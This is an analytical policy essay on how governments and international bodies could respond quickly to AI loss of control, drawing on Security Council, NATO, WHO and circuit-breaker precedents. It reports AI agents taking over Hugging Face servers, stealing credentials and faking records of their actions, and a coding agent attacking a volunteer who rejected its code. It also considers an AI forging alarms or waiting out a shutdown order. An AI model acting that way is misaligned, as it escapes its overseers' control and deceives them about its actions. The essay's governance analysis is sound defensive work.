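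Criterion 3 makes the framework relevant to a fast takeoff because, like the proposal by Gomez and Machado in the first section, it lets an assessor escalate before anyone has confirmed harm. It is modeled on a World Health Organization rule that requires countries to report even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox.

Five of the ten incidents were classified as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code. It also worked for harms that were individually small. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. One image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, but the pattern as a whole scored 4 or 5.

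The only case classed as loss of control was rated "alert". A coding agent had researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so no developer could report having lost control. The rating is awkward because loss of control is the type of incident that most needs speed, but it may have been right, since a dispute over software was not an international emergency.

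Ten cases chosen and judged by the framework's own designers cannot show how often it would miss a real emergency or raise a false alarm. The later incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are a harder test. By 5 July, OpenAI's responders had found an administrator-level compromise by agents in a test, which arguably met the condition of lost developer control six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The pattern criterion would also have linked this discovery to the sightings in May and June, since all involved agents misusing the same server. The framework would therefore have given a usable warning if it had been applied promptly.

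But only OpenAI could have applied it. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for this problem, in which developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it, and they cite it to argue for mandatory reporting. They also left the delay before detection out of their criteria because it depends on the monitoring, not the incident. That is reasonable for sorting incidents, but the framework therefore does nothing to shorten the longest delays in the table.

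### Reporting deadlines and a window of hours

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. Developers have two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as a model exfiltrating its own weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to people's health. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fifteen days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

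A developer that took its full two days would leave one day of the first section's 72-hour window for everything else, even if it had detected the problem immediately. The five-day limit, which covers weights leaving the developer's control, is longer than the whole window. Once the weights have left, switching off the original data centre no longer works. California's 24-hour limit would fit, but few early signs of lost control would show the imminent risk of death that triggers it.

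A loss of control may also not trigger a reporting deadline. Gomez and colleagues point out that under the AI Act and SB 53, events mostly become reportable only after harm has occurred. The only provision they find that applies without confirmed harm is one in SB 53 on models that use deceptive techniques to subvert their developer's controls. These laws are designed to hold companies to account and help regulators learn from accidents, and a delay of several days is tolerable for those purposes. A five-day limit would still have been an improvement in Australia, where OpenAI took at least 29 days to send its email after recording the breach.

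Other guidance is less useful for timing a response. A planner who followed the RAND study's advice would have no clear threshold for declaring an emergency, and so would still have to choose when any deadline begins. The gradual signs that the Institute for Security and Technology expects could give months of warning, but they suit regular review better than an alarm, because no single instance of a model being evasive would justify an emergency call to a head of government.

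If there were only hours to respond, a preliminary notice would be more useful than a faster full report. A developer could tell a designated office within an hour or two that it had an unexplained event meeting one of the immediate-escalation conditions, then send evidence as it emerged. Most of these notices would be false alarms, which would be tolerable only if the first response required little effort, such as putting staff on call and preserving records, and if developers faced no penalty for false alarms reported in good faith.

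### When a malfunction looks like an attack

Confirmation also means finding out who or what is responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI was the company best placed to identify the attacker, but it first thought of itself as a possible victim. The day after the announcement, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents may have been the intruders.

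A mistake like this could be dangerous between two rival states. An agent that steals passwords and takes over servers leaves much the same traces whether a government directed it or nobody did. Identifying the model would not show which had happened, as the espionage campaign using Claude Code shows. Investigators who found signs of Claude in a power company's network would still have to work out whether a hostile state had sent it or a test had gone wrong. The state hosting the model might truthfully call it an accident, but a state that had ordered the attack would say the same.

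The Hugging Face case was resolved quickly once OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored, and asked the company about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response to the attack. It had also found the address of OpenAI's server and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage. Each company could therefore check the other's claims against its own records. States could do the same over a direct channel if they had agreed beforehand what to exchange. They would be more reluctant than the two companies, because the records that prove an incident was accidental also reveal weaknesses in the victim's defences. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts for a similar reason, to protect the organisations whose systems Claude had entered.

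A state can also warn others before it knows whether an event was deliberate. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because assessors can rarely determine it at the start, and the World Health Organization's rules likewise require notification whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. But under their first criterion, assessors must still establish whether an AI system was involved. Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed any role for AI. If an AI intrusion looked like the work of ordinary hackers, assessors could discard it in the same way, and no warning would go out until the attribution was corrected.

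## How fast standing international bodies have decided in emergencies

Once a warning reaches other governments, an international body still has to meet, agree on something and get its members to carry it out. Four timestamps are enough to measure how long this takes: when the emergency began, when the body first met, when it formally decided, and when anything changed in practice. Counting only from the start of the meeting to the vote would make almost any council look fast, because it leaves out the delays before and after.

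The UN Security Council is the obvious body to measure because it can impose sanctions and authorise force. It has fifteen members. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, five of them are permanent and can each veto its decisions: the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom.

### Korea in June 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea early on Sunday 25 June 1950, and officials recorded the times of most later steps. The table assumes that the attack began at 4 a.m. in Korea, which was 3 p.m. on Saturday in New York. American officials said only that it began in the "early morning hours", so the elapsed times could be off by an hour or two.

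| Step | New York time | Time since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion begins | about 3 p.m., 24 June | 0 |
| First telegram from the US ambassador reaches Washington | 9:26 p.m., 24 June | 6 hours |
| United States asks for a Council meeting | 3 a.m., 25 June | 12 hours |
| Council meets | 2 p.m., 25 June | 23 hours |
| Council demands a ceasefire and withdrawal | shortly before 6 p.m., 25 June | 27 hours |
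| US president announces air and naval support for the South | noon, 27 June | 69 hours |
| Council meets again and recommends military help | from 3 p.m., 27 June | 72 hours or more |
| Council authorises a joint military command | 7 July | 13 days |

The U.S. Department of State's *The outbreak of hostilities in Korea*, a collection of diplomatic papers, gives the arrival time of the first telegram. According to the department's *Editorial Note*, an American diplomat telephoned the UN Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, at 3 a.m., read him the request for a meeting, and confirmed it in writing later that morning. *The United States and the United Nations React*, a chapter from a history of the war, describes how the Security Council met that afternoon and debated and amended a draft before voting.

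In its *Resolution of 25 June 1950* (1950), the Council declared the attack a breach of the peace. It called on North Korea to withdraw to the 38th parallel, the line between the two states, and asked all UN members to give "every assistance". Two days later, citing a report by a UN commission on Korea, the Council noted that North Korean forces had neither stopped fighting nor withdrawn.

A national government committed military forces before the Council recommended doing so. On 27 June, President Harry Truman cited the Council's request for assistance and announced that he had ordered American forces to support the South (Truman Library, 1950). The Council met three hours later and recommended that members help repel the attack. In the first section's invented example, the window for acting was 72 hours, so a Council working at its 1950 speed would have started discussing force just as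 the window closed.

The debate and the vote took less than four of the 27 hours before the first resolution, so even an instant decision would have come after about 23 hours. About six hours passed before Washington heard from its ambassador, and nearly six more before the United States asked for a meeting. Assembling the Council then took 11 hours, much of it overnight. Meeting by video could save some of that time, but it would rely on the same networks that governments might need to cut in an AI emergency.

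The Council took 15 hours to get from the American request to a vote, while OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access. Against agents that fast, a vote would have come too late to prevent the takeover of the servers, though it might still have been in time to help contain what came next.

Truman's early action also shows a danger of letting members act before a council has agreed on the details. In the same statement, he went beyond the Council's request by ordering the US fleet to prevent any attack on Formosa (Taiwan) and speeding up military aid to the Philippines and Indochina. A government responding to a loose request for help against a runaway AI might likewise use the emergency to damage a rival's AI industry.

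### Why the Council could act so quickly

The Council could act so quickly mainly because the Soviet Union happened to be absent. It had been boycotting the Council since January in a dispute over which government should hold China's seat, and its delegate did not return until August. A Soviet vote against any of the three resolutions would have blocked it. The United Nations lists a competing draft at each of the first two meetings, and each draft won only one vote. Yugoslavia abstained on the first resolution and voted against the second, but it had no veto. The boycott backfired so badly that no permanent member has much reason to repeat it.

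North Korea's invasion was also hard to dispute. The American request relied on little more than an ambassador's report and news that North Korean radio had declared war. This was enough because many people could see an army crossing a border, and because the UN already had a commission on Korea to report to it. In October 1949 the General Assembly had found that South Korea's government was lawfully established, so delegates did not have to settle that question first.

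An AI emergency would probably begin with much less agreement about the facts than there was in Korea. The UN has no observers inside AI companies. Its nearest equivalent to the commission it had in Korea is a scientific panel on AI, which published an account of the Hugging Face break-in as the General Assembly opened in September 2026, about two months after the event. That is quick for a scientific assessment, but within two days the Council had the commission's report on whether the invaders had complied with its demands.

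Korea also shows that organising an operation takes much longer than making a declaration. The Council needed 27 hours to condemn the invasion, about three days to recommend military help and 13 days to authorise a joint command. Support fell as the commitments grew, from nine votes for the first resolution to seven for each of the others. Egypt and India took no part in the vote on military help. Condemning a loss of control over AI might be as easy as condemning the invasion. But an order to close particular data centres would impose costs on particular countries, and the delegates would have to know which data centres to name.

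North Korea's attack came as a surprise even though the threat was known. According to an account in *The United States and the United Nations React*, it had been known for months that North Korea could attack, but no intelligence agency was known to have focused on Korea as the place where an attack was imminent. Governments watching AI capabilities rise could similarly know that a dangerous system was possible without knowing which company would lose control, or when.

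The UN Security Council's response to the Korean War does not show how fast the Council usually acts. The case is famous partly because the Council did act. When the Council deadlocks, there is no resolution to time, so a list of its quickest resolutions would make it look much faster than it is. Korea is also a poor guide to the World Health Organization, NATO or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which have different members and procedures. Some bodies can save time by letting an official act without a vote.

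The North Korean army was also a slow adversary. It could ignore a resolution, but it could not copy itself to another continent during the debate, as an AI might. For an AI emergency, the 27 hours is better read as an indication of what the Council can do when almost everything favours it.

### The Council's meeting on AI in September 2026

The Council had discussed AI several times before it took up loss of control. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and its second in December 2024, under an American one, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council. Members also met informally on narrower subjects such as hate speech. They held another informal session on 2 September 2026, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) describes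 as focused on practical matters.

The meeting of 23 September, which France called while holding the Council's presidency, was the first to concentrate on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. On that reasoning AI falls within the Council's remit, but the argument concerns people misusing AI and would not settle whether the Council should act against a system that nobody was directing.

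The meeting came 64 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. France had planned a high-level briefing for the week when ministers were in New York anyway, so the delay is not a fair measure of how fast the Council could respond, but it does show that an incident of this size did not prompt an immediate meeting. Some members would also have arrived unaware of the latest case, the Medicare breach, which Australia's prime minister revealed that same day, six weeks after OpenAI's security team learned of it.

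Four people from outside government briefed the Security Council's members: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio told the members they faced a threat none of them could contain alone. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine and aviation, and developers to prove to independent experts that a system was safe to train before training it. He also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

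The executives made several proposals that would speed up the early steps of a response. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for systems to report and classify incidents rapidly, and for secure channels between governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that affect global security, and ways for states to verify what AI models can do. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions.

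These measures would help with detection, confirmation and notification, which took most of the time in the 2026 incidents. Delangue's proposal would be especially useful for confirmation, because Hugging Face and OpenAI established what had happened by comparing their records. But none of the proposals that Xinhua reported would give the Council a quick way to order a shutdown or anyone to carry it out.

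The United States opposed new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". President Donald Trump had said the day before that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

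China was more open to a role for the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that its ambassador, Fu Cong, also insisted that countries should be free to choose their own AI technology and warned against forming cliques that force others to take sides. China could accept UN oversight in general and still refuse to let the Council close a Chinese data centre.

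Russia's representative called for each state to decide on its own controls, with any international dialogue held between governments and based on consensus, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). A strict consensus rule would be even slower than the Council's procedure because it would in effect give every participating government a veto.

### What a veto would mean in an AI crisis

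Nobody had to vote on an emergency measure in September. In a real crisis, a government might ask the Council to order a shutdown, and the country most affected might well be a permanent member. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) cites data showing that the United States hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers, with China second. In 1950 the invader had no seat on the Council and its most powerful ally was absent, but in an AI crisis the country where the system was running would probably be present and able to veto the order.

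If that country agreed that the system was dangerous and could still switch it off, it would not need the Council's permission to act on its own territory, and waiting for a vote would only waste time.

The veto would matter most if the host government denied that anyone had lost control, or believed that its engineers were about to regain control. The government would have most of the evidence and a motive to play down the problem, since a shutdown might end its lead over its rival. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home. They are writing about peacetime agreements, but a government with those concerns is unlikely to become more willing to open its leading laboratory while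 accused of endangering the world.

A permanent member could also delay a decision until it was too late to act, without casting a veto, by asking for more evidence or proposing amendments. Each of these steps might be reasonable, but if a system were likely to copy itself abroad within hours, a day of such talks would have the same result as a veto.

The Security Council would find it easier to agree if copies of the AI system had already spread to countries without a veto, because the permanent members might then all want the same thing. The Council could ask every state to search for the copies and disconnect them. This is the AI emergency that most resembles Korea in 1950. A decision within 27 hours could be valuable, because the search might last for weeks and governments would need each other's permission to search across borders. But by then the best chance of containing the system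 at its source would have passed.

The worst case for the Council would be an incident that one permanent member mistook for an attack by another. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally damaged a Chinese power grid during a test. China might ask the Council to condemn the United States, which would veto the resolution even if it was telling the truth about the accident. The meeting could let both sides present evidence, but it would be unlikely to produce a joint order to stop the agent while they disagreed about who had sent it.

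Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis shortens the time governments take to decide, weakens vetoes and makes coordination more attractive. They cite nuclear and banking rules, but governments adopted those after the immediate emergency, when the consequences of inaction had become obvious. These cases are good evidence that a disaster can break a political deadlock, but weaker evidence that it can do so within hours.

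Vetoes can still block the UN Security Council in a severe crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations describes it as paralysed over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. Those wars set permanent members or their partners against each other, whereas an AI system outside anyone's control could threaten all five. Bengio made a version of this argument when he told the Security Council's members that the race to build more powerful AI threatens every nation. In an emergency, the argument would persuade them only if they had evidence they all trusted that the system was out of control.

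Kratsios's speech is therefore weak evidence about how the United States would vote in an emergency. He was rejecting permanent structures and limits on development, and a government can oppose both and still want help with an immediate threat. Borenstein and Peltz report that the United States was discussing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents with China at the same time. The American position does more harm to preparation for an emergency than to the response. In 1950 the UN already had a commission to report on Korea, and the Council could act on its findings. Without an agreed way to report and verify AI incidents, the members would begin an emergency meeting by arguing over what had happened.

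## Giving someone authority to act in advance

In 1950 the Security Council took 15 hours to vote after receiving a request. Governments could avoid such a delay by agreeing beforehand that a named person may act in a defined emergency. Whoever drafts such a power must decide who holds it, what triggers it, which acts it covers, how long an order lasts, and who can revoke it.

The choice of trigger can determine whether a response is fast enough. The hypothetical response in the first section took 90 hours, but the window was 72. Suppose a duty officer replaces the committee, so that notification and the decision take an hour each instead of 4 and 10. The response then takes 78 hours, which is still too long. If the officer may also act on an unconfirmed report, the 24 hours of confirmation can come after the shutdown, and the response takes 54 hours, within the window. Delegation helps most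 when the person with authority can act on weaker evidence than a council would want. That makes mistakes more likely, so the other four choices have to limit the damage a mistake can do.

### Nuclear weapons under Eisenhower

The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes the most extreme precedent, instructions that President Dwight Eisenhower approved in late 1959 to let top commanders use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies. The instructions were secret for almost forty years. Eisenhower had begun in the mid-1950s with a narrower permission, for the air defence of American territory. According to the Archive, he later extended it to other nuclear attacks that left no time, or no means, to reach higher authorities. The heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command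 were among those given this authority.

The drafters tried to limit what a commander could do. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, summarises a 1957 draft that restricted commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and made them report to the president immediately. One provision in the orders to Strategic Air Command, in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, applied only if a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, as authenticated by procedures the president had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs of Staff was impossible. Under the parallel orders in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, commanders had to respect agreements with friendly countries from which they launched weapons, and to warn bomber crews that they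 might be recalled before reaching their targets.

An order to disconnect a data centre can be reversed if the alarm proves false, much as a bomber can be recalled but a missile can't. That is a good reason to delegate the authority to disconnect more freely than anyone should delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons.

The loss-of-contact condition worked badly in the Pacific because it was meant for a catastrophe but was met on ordinary days. According to *Pre delegation authority*, an encyclopaedia article, communications between Washington and the Pacific commander, Admiral Felt, at his headquarters in Hawaii regularly failed, so he held the authority for part of every day. He also passed it to the next level of command. The drafters of an AI mandate should check how often their trigger, such as missing logs or a developer that does not answer, would occur in a normal month.

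Secrecy would also be a mistake for AI. A mandate cannot reassure a rival state that doesn't know about it, and a company that receives an order from an unknown office will waste hours checking that it is genuine. The official American position today is that only the president can authorise nuclear use, according to a Defense Department handbook cited by The Republic of Agora (2025).

### NATO's air defence

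NATO's members have openly delegated a military power to an international command for decades. Alliance policy permanently gives NATO their national authority to defend allies from air and missile attack. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, NATO's top military officer in Europe, is responsible for air defence. Three operations centres, in Spain, Germany and Norway, monitor up to 30,000 aircraft movements a day. If an aircraft needs intercepting, the relevant centre chooses the base from which fighters take off. The pilots obey because their governments have already placed them under NATO command.

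The people who hold this authority also get a lot of practice. *Allied air forces demonstrate sustained NATO air policing across eastern flank* (Chomsky) reports that NATO's air forces scrambled more than 500 times in 2025, or more than once a day. An AI duty officer who had never issued an order would be in a much weaker position.

When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, allied aircraft engaged them the same night. They did not have to wait for the political response because the plans already existed. Poland asked for formal consultations within eleven hours, and NATO had organised a new operation, Eastern Sentry, within 72 (Lauterbach, 2026).

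Even close allies were slow to hand over the decision to shoot. In the Baltic mission, which began in 2004, governments let NATO direct the interceptors but kept the authority to open fire. They gave up that authority only at the Ankara summit in July 2026, after 22 years and a series of Russian incursions. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* reports that it now passes from the Supreme Commander down to the pilot, and quotes Estonia's defence minister as saying that "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button". Governments would probably have to delegate powers over AI in the same order, allowing inspection and temporary disconnection long before anything destructive.

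### The WHO and the UN Emergency Platform

The Director-General of the World Health Organization has a much weaker power, which is to decide under the International Health Regulations whether an outbreak is an international emergency. The Director-General must consult the country concerned and take advice from an expert committee, but neither the country nor the committee can block the decision. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although his committee had not reached a consensus. The declaration allows him to issue recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he renews them. Governments may ignore these recommendations, which is largely why states can tolerate one official holding this power.

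UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something similar for all kinds of crisis. He proposed an Emergency Platform in 2021 and detailed it in a 2023 policy brief. The Stimson Center (2024) describes it as a way for him to release existing resources and divide the work among governments, UN agencies and others after a global shock. It would have been activated by him for a limited period rather than set up as a permanent institution.

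States did not give the Secretary-General the platform. The Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024, asks him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within existing authorities and in consultation with member states. Even that is non-binding, as Dialogue Initiatives' *An Uncertain Summit, Amidst an Uncertain Future for the UN* notes. *Future Pact*, a partisan account on the blog cocotteminute, reports that Russia and several other states protective of their sovereignty opposed strengthening the Secretary-General's powers. The proposal gave them grounds to object because it would have let one official decide what counted as a global shock.

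The platform was far milder than NATO's air-defence command, yet it failed. NATO's members, unlike the UN's, share an adversary and have agreed on a narrow trigger, an unidentified or hostile aircraft in a defined airspace. An AI mandate for "global emergencies" would probably meet the same resistance, but one limited to a few observable events in listed data centres might not.

### Proposals for AI

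The most detailed international proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI development well short of superintelligence. The two countries would form an Executive Council, and a technical body under a Director-General would track chips and monitor AI training.

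The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General could change these limits immediately. The change would last thirty days and then need the Council's approval. The technical body could also pause a training run, or a class of them, if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour, and would decide when training could resume.

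Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council could recall the Director-General. The draft leaves unclear whether a veto could end an emergency change before the thirty days were up. If it could, the veto problem would return within hours of the order. Otherwise, the two governments would be giving an official real power over their own companies for a month.

The pause order applies to training, so it would not cover a system that has escaped control and is already running. Scher and colleagues accept that their framework concentrates on training and that controls on running models would be more invasive. They aim to halt development before anyone builds a dangerous system. To help in the emergency considered here, the treaty would have to be in force years earlier, or someone would have to extend the order to cover models in use.

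Other proposals in 2026 were less specific about emergencies. OpenAI supported a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, called for an international AI agency. In October about 400 researchers asked for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The campaign group PauseAI wants an agency to approve large training runs and deployments. Advance approval is slow and careful, so an agency set up to do it would need a separate power to order an emergency halt at any hour. Giving that power to such an agency would still make sense, since Wilkinson and colleagues find that crisis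 governance works best when it can use existing institutions and monitoring.

American legislators have written more about halting AI models than international bodies have. Under a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A cybersecurity agency would define which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would give the government that power. In November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a planned bill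 that would include emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

Anthropic gave lawmakers a proposal with a narrower trigger for government action. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government act only on imminent, catastrophic risks, and that critics accused it of letting technology companies set acceptable body counts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* puts the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and reports that the Commerce Department would hold the power to act. A numerical threshold gives companies more certainty than "serious and immediate danger" does. But an official who learned of OpenAI's compromised server on 5 July would have struggled to show that 50 lives were at stake.

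In November, California's government also recommended a power to order an immediate shutdown. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises both that proposal and the Jacobs outline because summaries of them do not specify what evidence would justify an order. It also argues that an order is of little use if nobody has tested the shutdown or worked out which other systems depend on the model.

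### Who would obey an order

An international officer has no police and would depend on people in the host country to carry out any order. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares legal powers to halt AI systems, including a South Korean power to order AI businesses to stop or correct a safety violation and a Vietnamese power to require the suspension of systems already running. It finds nothing binding in the OECD's AI principles or in the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

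The simplest arrangement is for each host state to pass a law making the officer's order binding on companies without a minister's signature. The officer would then contact the developer and the data centre directly and inform the government at the same time. If the order had to go through a ministry, the ministry would in practice make the decision.

Fines would do little to enforce an order in a crisis. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, a company that ignored a shutdown order would owe up to $20 million a day, or $60 million over a 72-hour window. A developer that believed it was days from superintelligence might well pay. Inspectors on site would help more. MIRI's treaty would station American and Chinese inspectors wherever a monitored training run takes place, and they could at least report within minutes whether staff had complied. Scher and colleagues also mention switches inside data centres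 that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips, though they leave these out of their draft. The switches would work without the host's cooperation, but either state could use them to cripple the other's AI industry, and so could any AI system that gained access to them.

### Objections

Whoever holds this authority could abuse it. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty contains tools an authoritarian could misuse, but argue that an unregulated race is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That is a reason to accept some risk, but narrowing the office's powers would reduce it. An officer who can only pause a system, not direct or seize it, has little to gain personally. Favouritism is the greater danger, because pausing one company for a month near the end of a takeoff could give its rival the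 lead. An order that pauses comparable projects everywhere, as MIRI's "class of training runs" would allow, removes most of that advantage.

Governments will also object on grounds of sovereignty. NATO's smaller members accepted a foreign commander over their skies because in return they were protected by fighter jets they did not own. The United States and China would give up more than other countries because they host most of the compute, and neither needs help to switch off its own data centres. But each could gain assurance that the other would stop too. If that is not enough for them to accept a shared officer, each could appoint its own, with matching mandates and a duty to inform the other.

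A holder may also hesitate. On a simple calculation, a pause is worthwhile if

*p* > *c* / *L*

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *c* is the cost of a needless pause, and *L* is the loss that a timely pause would prevent. If a needless pause costs $1 billion and a real loss of control would cost $1 trillion, the officer should act at any probability above 0.1%. With the monitor in the third section, fewer than 1% of alarms were genuine, so an officer who acted on those alarms could be following the rule correctly and still be wrong 99 times in 100. Few people would keep doing that, or keep the job if they did. The remedy is to lower *c*. An officer who can isolate one model for a few hours, instead of closing a company, can afford to be wrong often. A mandate can also let a deputy act if the officer does not answer within an hour.

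The hardest objection is that an AI system might deceive or capture the office. It could forge an alarm to stop a rival system, or forge reassurance to protect itself. OpenAI's agents faked records of their actions in 2026. Eisenhower's authentication requirement suggests a partial answer, which is to agree beforehand on people and channels that do not depend on the suspect system. MIRI's technical body would also pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing, so an AI would have to fool three sets of analysts. Lifting an order should require stronger evidence than issuing one, because forged reassurance may end any chance of containment, while a forged alarm causes an unnecessary pause.

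### A sample mandate

A mandate built on these precedents might read as follows.

1. The states that host most advanced compute jointly appoint a duty officer and two deputies. One of the three is always on call.
2. The officer may act when a developer reports that it has lost control of a model or that the model's weights have left its systems. The officer may also act when two sources with independent records report either event. Nobody has to show that harm has occurred.
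3. The officer may order a developer and its data centres to pause a named model, disconnect it from outside networks and preserve all records. The officer may pause similar projects in every member state, but may not seize a model, enter a building or use force.
4. An order lasts 72 hours. The host government and one other member can extend it, up to thirty days in total.
5. The host government can end an order early only if another member has seen the evidence and agrees. The members can dismiss the officer at any time, but a dismissal does not cancel an order already in force.

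The mandate would fail if the developer kept quiet, since few outsiders have their own records that could meet the alternative condition. It would also fail if the host government told the company to ignore the order, although the other members would learn of the refusal within hours. The officer could not reach copies on computers that no member had listed. A system capable of planning might behave perfectly for 72 hours while it waited for the order to lapse, as Gruetzemacher expects of an adversarial AI.

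Advance authority could also fail gradually, before any crisis. After a few expensive false alarms, members might require the officer to gather more evidence before each order, then to call the host government, and eventually to get its consent. The officer would still be on call, but ordering a halt would take as long as if members had to vote on it.

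## Measures that take effect automatically

An automatic trigger removes the duty officer from the response. In the 72-hour example, an officer who could act on an unconfirmed report cut the response from 90 hours to 54. An automatic rule would cut it to 52, saving only the two hours the officer needed to receive the warning and decide. The rule's main advantage over a good officer is that nobody can delay it by asking for more evidence or by hesitating after a run of false alarms. It would save far more time if sensors could also do the detection, which took 40 hours in the example.

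Governments would still argue about when to act, but they would do so beforehand, while drafting the condition. They would have to agree on what to measure, who measures it and what level triggers action. Four earlier mechanisms show how much depends on the drafting.

| Mechanism | What sets it off | Time until it takes effect | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock-market halts | Share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Seconds | Nothing, for shares |
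| "Snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran | A complaint by a party to the 2015 nuclear deal | 30 days | One government must complain |
| World Bank pandemic bonds | Deaths, spread and growth of an outbreak | 27 days from meeting the growth test to dividing up the money | A firm does the calculation and donors allocate the money |
| Soviet Perimeter system | Nuclear explosions and loss of contact with leaders | Unknown | Leaders switch it on and a crew probably decides |

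### Stock-market circuit breakers

American exchanges adopted automatic halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in one day the previous October. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how they have repeatedly changed the levels since. The first rule halted trading after falls of 250 and 400 points, which were then about 12% and 19% of the index. As the index rose, falls of that size became smaller percentages. The exchanges raised the first level to 350 points in 1997, but when the halts were first triggered that October, the Dow was down only 4.54%. It had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

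The exchanges then switched to levels of 10%, 20% and 30%. These proved too high in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9% within minutes and recovered without triggering a halt. The present levels of 7%, 13% and 20% date from 2012. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes and the third closes the market for the day.

In March 2020 the 7% circuit breaker tripped four times in eight trading days. On 16 March it tripped one second after the market opened. Each time, computers halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. The main futures exchange relied on its staff to act on a conference call. They took about a minute to halt trading, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in that time. The Working Group concluded that the halts had apparently calmed trading without doing harm. Its members were exchanges advised by trading firms, and nobody can know how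 those days would have gone without the halts, but the mechanism worked as its designers intended.

A published limit may also change behaviour as people approach it. In 2016 an advisory subcommittee cited evidence from China that traders sold faster near the limit, to get out before the market closed. The Working Group found no such "magnet effect" at the 7% limit in March 2020. AI developers could still react this way because they might lose their lead during a halt, whereas traders lose only 15 minutes. A company nearing a compute limit would have a reason to run its riskiest experiments before reaching it.

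### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

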